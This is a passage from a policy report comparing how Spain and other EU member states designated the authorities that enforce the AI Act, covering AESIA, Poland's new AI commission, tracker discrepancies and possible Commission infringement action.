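Gago spent eight years at the Commission working on health policy and data law, then four as an adviser to the Spanish secretary of state, according to *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. That experience may make cooperation easier. When AESIA announced his appointment, it stated its intentions in general terms, referring to a new phase and public confidence in AI.

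No joint investigation, request for model information or referral from AESIA to the AI Office appears to have become public. This is unsurprising because the enforcement powers date only from August 2026 and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Future cases may be only partly public. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, fines and binding commitments and name the companies, but the Digital Omnibus does not require it to publish national authorities' requests or its reasons for refusing them.

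## How other member states named their authorities, compared with Spain

Spain, like many other states, missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for designating its authorities. It is unusual because it had founded AESIA two years earlier. The states that finished first mostly gave the job to existing bodies. By mid-August 2026, Germany and Poland also had laws in force of the kind Spain still lacks.

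### The count since August 2025

The Commission expected the delay. On 26 June 2025 Roberto Viola, the head of its digital department, reminded every government of the deadline in a letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An attached form asked governments that would be late to list the remaining steps and give an expected adoption date.

According to the 2025 study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had not announced their choice of authorities or had not put it into law.

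Member states were still slow to name their authorities over the following months. In March 2026 Marcelin counted eight states on the Commission's list of contact points, and the list had not grown by April. The Future of Life Institute counted somewhat more on 17 June 2026.

| Status in June 2026 | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: both kinds of authority designated | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
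| Partly clear: a draft law, an announcement or only one authority | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Unclear: no authority designated | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany's law took effect on 29 July and most of Poland's on 11 August, bringing the number of member states that have clearly named their authorities to at least 11. The number may be higher, because several other governments were working on drafts in June.

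### Why the lists disagree

Only five states appear both on the Commission's April list and among the Institute's nine clear cases: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. The two months between the lists explain little of the difference, since the Commission's list had no entry for Denmark or Finland, although Denmark's law had been in force since the previous August and Finland's since January.

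The European Commission publishes contact points after governments have notified them and it has considered the notifications. The Institute's list instead shows whether a state has designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority in national law. A state can therefore have designated both in law and still be missing from the Commission's list, either because it has not sent the notification or because the Commission has not finished considering it.

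The lists also differ in the other direction, so neither is reliable enough to use alone. Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on the Commission's list, but the Institute considered them only partly clear. Latvia's entry lacked the asterisk for a pending decision, although the Institute knew only of a government report recommending which bodies to choose. Slovenia's entry had an asterisk in April, but according to the Institute its law had taken effect five months earlier.

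The Institute's tracker lists AESIA as Spain's designated contact point and market surveillance authority, and describes only the notifying authority as a proposal. The Commission's asterisk and AESIA's own account from August 2025 contradict this. AESIA better fits a category in the tracker from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, for authorities identified in a draft law or other formal communication but not yet officially designated.

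The Institute's rating also does not depend on penalties. A state can count as clear while its authority still lacks the power to fine.

### Denmark, Italy and Ireland

Denmark's Law No. 467 took effect on the day of the deadline, 2 August 2025. Under this law, the Agency for Digital Government is Denmark's contact point and notifying authority. It also coordinates market surveillance, which it shares with the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration. All three bodies existed before the law.

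Italy followed with Law No. 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025. The law made the National Cybersecurity Agency the market surveillance authority and contact point, and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. Parliament also authorised the government to settle further matters by decree, which the law's title calls "delegations to the Government".

The Institute's tracker also describes Italy as the first member state to pass a national law implementing the AI Act, but by the tracker's own dates the Danish law was in force more than two months before the Italian one. Italy's parliament gave its final approval only in September 2025. The claim may be about scope. Denmark's act is called a set of "supplementary provisions" to the EU regulation, whereas the title of Italy's law covers artificial intelligence in general, so Italy may have the first broad national AI law.

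Ireland named its authorities by statutory instrument, which a minister can issue without taking a new bill through parliament. Statutory Instrument No. 366 of 2025 designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and made the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment the contact point. Ireland has four notifying authorities, including the same minister and the medical products regulator.

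As of June 2026, Ireland expected to open a National AI Office by 2 August to coordinate the other authorities and take over as contact point. Ireland designated its authorities first and planned the dedicated AI body afterwards, while Spain did the reverse.

### Germany

Germany, Poland and Spain were at similar stages of legislating in June 2026. The German parliament had scheduled its debate and vote for 11 June (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). Poland's lower house passed its bill that day, and Spain's Congress published the Spanish AI bill a day later. The German and Polish laws were in force by mid-August, while the Spanish bill was still in Congress when the October dissolution ended it.

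The German cabinet approved its draft law on 10 February 2026, six months after the deadline. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, later cleared the law, according to *KI-MIG* by TÜV-Verband, the testing companies' association. The association welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision in one place but called for the authorities to build up their capacity quickly.

Germany gave the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecommunications. It monitors whether AI systems comply with the Act and serves as the central complaints body, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur* adds that the agency is supposed to promote innovation, a combination of tasks that AESIA has too.

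The law also contains rules on fines, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026), an AI-written news article that cites the legal text. If so, Germany has rules that Spain lacks.

### Poland

Poland is the most useful comparison because, like Spain, it chose a new body. Its law creates the Commission on Development and Safety of AI as market surveillance authority and contact point, and makes the digital minister the notifying authority. President Karol Nawrocki signed the law in July 2026, according to *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita.

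Poland's AI law takes effect in stages so that the commission exists before it has to decide cases. Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026) reports that the digital ministry had to start setting up the commission from 28 July, that most provisions took effect on 11 August, and that the rules on inspections, proceedings and penalties followed at the end of October. The formal complaints procedure opened on 28 October, and the commission had to hold its first meeting by November.

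Poland's lower house appointed Pamela Krzypkowska as chair on 18 September, subject to the Senate's consent, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Sejm powołał szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026). By the end of the month she was giving interviews as chair. The headline of Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported that the first complaints were arriving before the formal procedure had opened.

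Krzypkowska said in Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) that her first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs. In Spain, the lapsed bill would have made AESIA responsible for both.

The Polish law lets a company send the commission its own legal assessment of an AI system, including one it has not yet launched, and ask whether the assessment is right. The Spanish plans described so far have no equivalent. The commission normally has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's assessment stands and binds the commission. A company that follows the resulting opinion cannot be put at a disadvantage for doing so if the commission later changes its position.

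The lawyer Gabriela Bar told Rzeczpospolita that this could be one of the most practical instruments in the law, since companies often struggle to apply very general rules to a specific product. The commission will also publish anonymised opinions so that other companies can learn from them. But the deadline is risky for a new regulator, because if the commission has too few staff to answer in time, it could be bound by a company's own reading of the law.

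### Spain beside the five

The table compares the six states on the four points that matter most for AESIA. For Spain, it shows the division of tasks in the lapsed bill.

| State | Main body | Market surveillance authorities | Link to the government | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | New agency, AESIA | Many, with AESIA as the largest | Under the digital ministry | Designation incomplete; no secure basis for fines |
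| Denmark | Existing digital agency | Three | Coordinator is a government agency | Designated since August 2025 |
| Italy | Existing cybersecurity agency | One main authority | Agency answers to the prime minister | Designated since October 2025 |
| Ireland | Existing bodies; new AI office planned | 15 | A minister is the contact point, as of June 2026 | Designated in 2025 |
| Germany | Existing network regulator | One central authority | Federal agency in a ministry's portfolio | Law in force since July 2026, with rules on fines |
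| Poland | New commission | One main authority | Parliament appoints the chair; ministry provides administrative support | Law in force since August 2026; penalty rules since late October |

Spain's choice of a new agency was rare. None of the nine states that the Institute rated clear in June 2026 relied on a newly created AI regulator, although Ireland was planning an AI office. Communications regulators have been the most popular choice. Ten states, including Lithuania, Slovenia, Sweden and Portugal, have given one a leading role or plan to. These regulators are attractive because they already have inspectors, lawyers and a settled legal status.

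Poland used a single law to create its commission and give it powers, with less than three months between the two steps. Spain founded AESIA in 2023 but left its powers for later. Austria has a milder version of this delay. It set up an AI Service Desk at its broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and a 2023 government plan indicated that the desk would eventually become a market surveillance authority. By June 2026, Austria had still not appointed one.

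Spain's bill fell somewhere between Ireland and Germany in the number of authorities, naming many bodies but giving AESIA the dominant role. An arrangement like Ireland's keeps AI supervision close to sector experts but depends heavily on coordination, which may be why Ireland also wanted a central office. Germany's makes it easier for a company or complainant to know where to go, but puts more pressure on one organisation to understand everything from hiring software to power grids.

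AESIA's dependence on a ministry looks less exceptional when compared with other member states. In Hungary, the market surveillance authority is a minister. Spain would therefore not be the only state having to answer whether its authority meets the Act's standard of independence, although the comparison does not show that AESIA meets it.

Poland gives its regulator more distance from the government than Spain does. Parliament chooses the chair for a five-year term, whereas in Spain a secretary of state proposed AESIA's last two directors. The Polish commission's staff must also act independently in carrying out its tasks. However, civil society groups questioned Krzypkowska about the commission's independence at a public hearing in the Senate, and the commission relies on the digital ministry for administrative support.

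The power to fine is the hardest point to compare. In its June 2025 letter, the European Commission asked governments to report their authorities and their penalty rules separately, because a state can have one without the other. The dates on which Denmark, Italy and Ireland designated their authorities therefore do not show whether those authorities can fine a company today. The evidence is better for Poland because its penalty rules have their own starting date. A Polish company that uses emotion recognition on its staff now faces a regulator with a legal basis for penalties, but a Spanish company doing the same does not.

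### Why so many states were late

Shortages of money and staff were part of the problem, and members of the AI Board had already complained about them in March 2025. But they cannot fully explain it, because a parliament can name an authority even when specialists are scarce.

Some governments started late. The Netherlands published its draft law in April 2026, eight months after the deadline, and Greece was still expecting to produce one in June. Romania's government adopted a memorandum proposing its authorities in March 2026. Others started early but stalled. Luxembourg introduced a draft law in December 2024 and had not passed it 18 months later. Spain is also in this group. The Spanish government approved a first draft in March 2025, eleven months before the German cabinet adopted the version it sent to parliament.

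*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that the draft plans generally centralised the notifying role but divided market surveillance among several bodies, each of which has to know where its responsibilities end. This complexity alone does not seem to explain the delays, since Ireland designated 15 authorities and still finished ahead of most of the EU.

The choice of legal instrument probably mattered more. Ireland used a statutory instrument and Hungary a government decree, neither of which needs a new act of parliament. Spain put the designation of its authorities, the penalties and the sensitive rules on police biometrics into one bill for an organic law, so all three were held up when the bill stalled.

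Spain might have been able to designate AESIA by decree first and legislate on fines later. The bill's drafters argued that penalties require a law, but it doesn't follow that designation requires one. A decree could have given the agency a firmer place in the Board's market surveillance group and in the procedures for sending cases to the AI Office.

Politics was also a factor, at least in Spain. The Commission's form asked late governments to mention any political circumstances that might affect their timetable, but in August 2025 nobody could have listed the election of November 2026.

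### Whether the Commission has taken states to task

By early December 2026, sixteen months after the deadline for naming AI Act authorities, no infringement procedure over missing authorities appears to have become public. The Commission has said only that it "may" open one.

The Commission opens an infringement procedure by sending a letter of formal notice, and it has done so under other EU laws, sometimes quickly. According to Agence Europe, it sent these letters to six states in April 2024, about two months after the deadline for naming coordinators under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

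Three of those six states, Estonia, Poland and Slovakia, had not designated a coordinator. The other three, Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Portugal, had designated one but not given it the necessary powers. This second group is the closest precedent for Spain, because it shows that the Commission expects a state to give the body it names the power to act.

Being late alongside many other states does not necessarily protect a state from formal action. Agence Europe reported formal notices to 18 states that had failed to appoint an authority under the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing. The 18 included Germany, Italy and Poland, but not Spain.

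The Commission has waited much longer in other cases. In November 2026 it wrote to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland about authorities they should have designated under the EU's deforestation law by 30 December 2023, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria received a letter even though it had designated authorities for every product except rubber. The four governments have two months to reply, after which the Commission may issue a reasoned opinion, the next formal step.

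These cases make it hard to predict what will happen to Spain. The Commission may be reluctant to press governments while most of the high-risk rules are still a year or more away. That reason has weakened since August 2026, because national authorities now have prohibitions and transparency duties to enforce. A letter from the Commission could give the next Spanish government a reason to prioritise the designation, though it would not itself give AESIA any powers.

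### AESIA's work with other authorities

AESIA has been helping other countries prepare to supervise AI, although its own legal position is incomplete. In 2026 it took part in a European Commission-funded project with Poland and Lithuania to advise them. Reports that September also described delegations visiting the agency in A Coruña.

Lithuania was already ahead of Spain on designation. The Institute rated it "clear" in June 2026, with the Communications Regulatory Authority as market surveillance authority and contact point and the Innovation Agency as notifying authority. Lithuania had also launched its own sandbox pilots. Poland overtook Spain in August, so both countries in the project now have a designated authority. AESIA, which is advising them, is still waiting for its own designation to become final.

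Even a country whose law is complete can need advice on testing a high-risk system or running a sandbox, and AESIA had practical experience from its pilot with twelve systems. Poland would probably benefit from that experience more than most countries, because its regulator is new and it wants to make its sandbox a priority.
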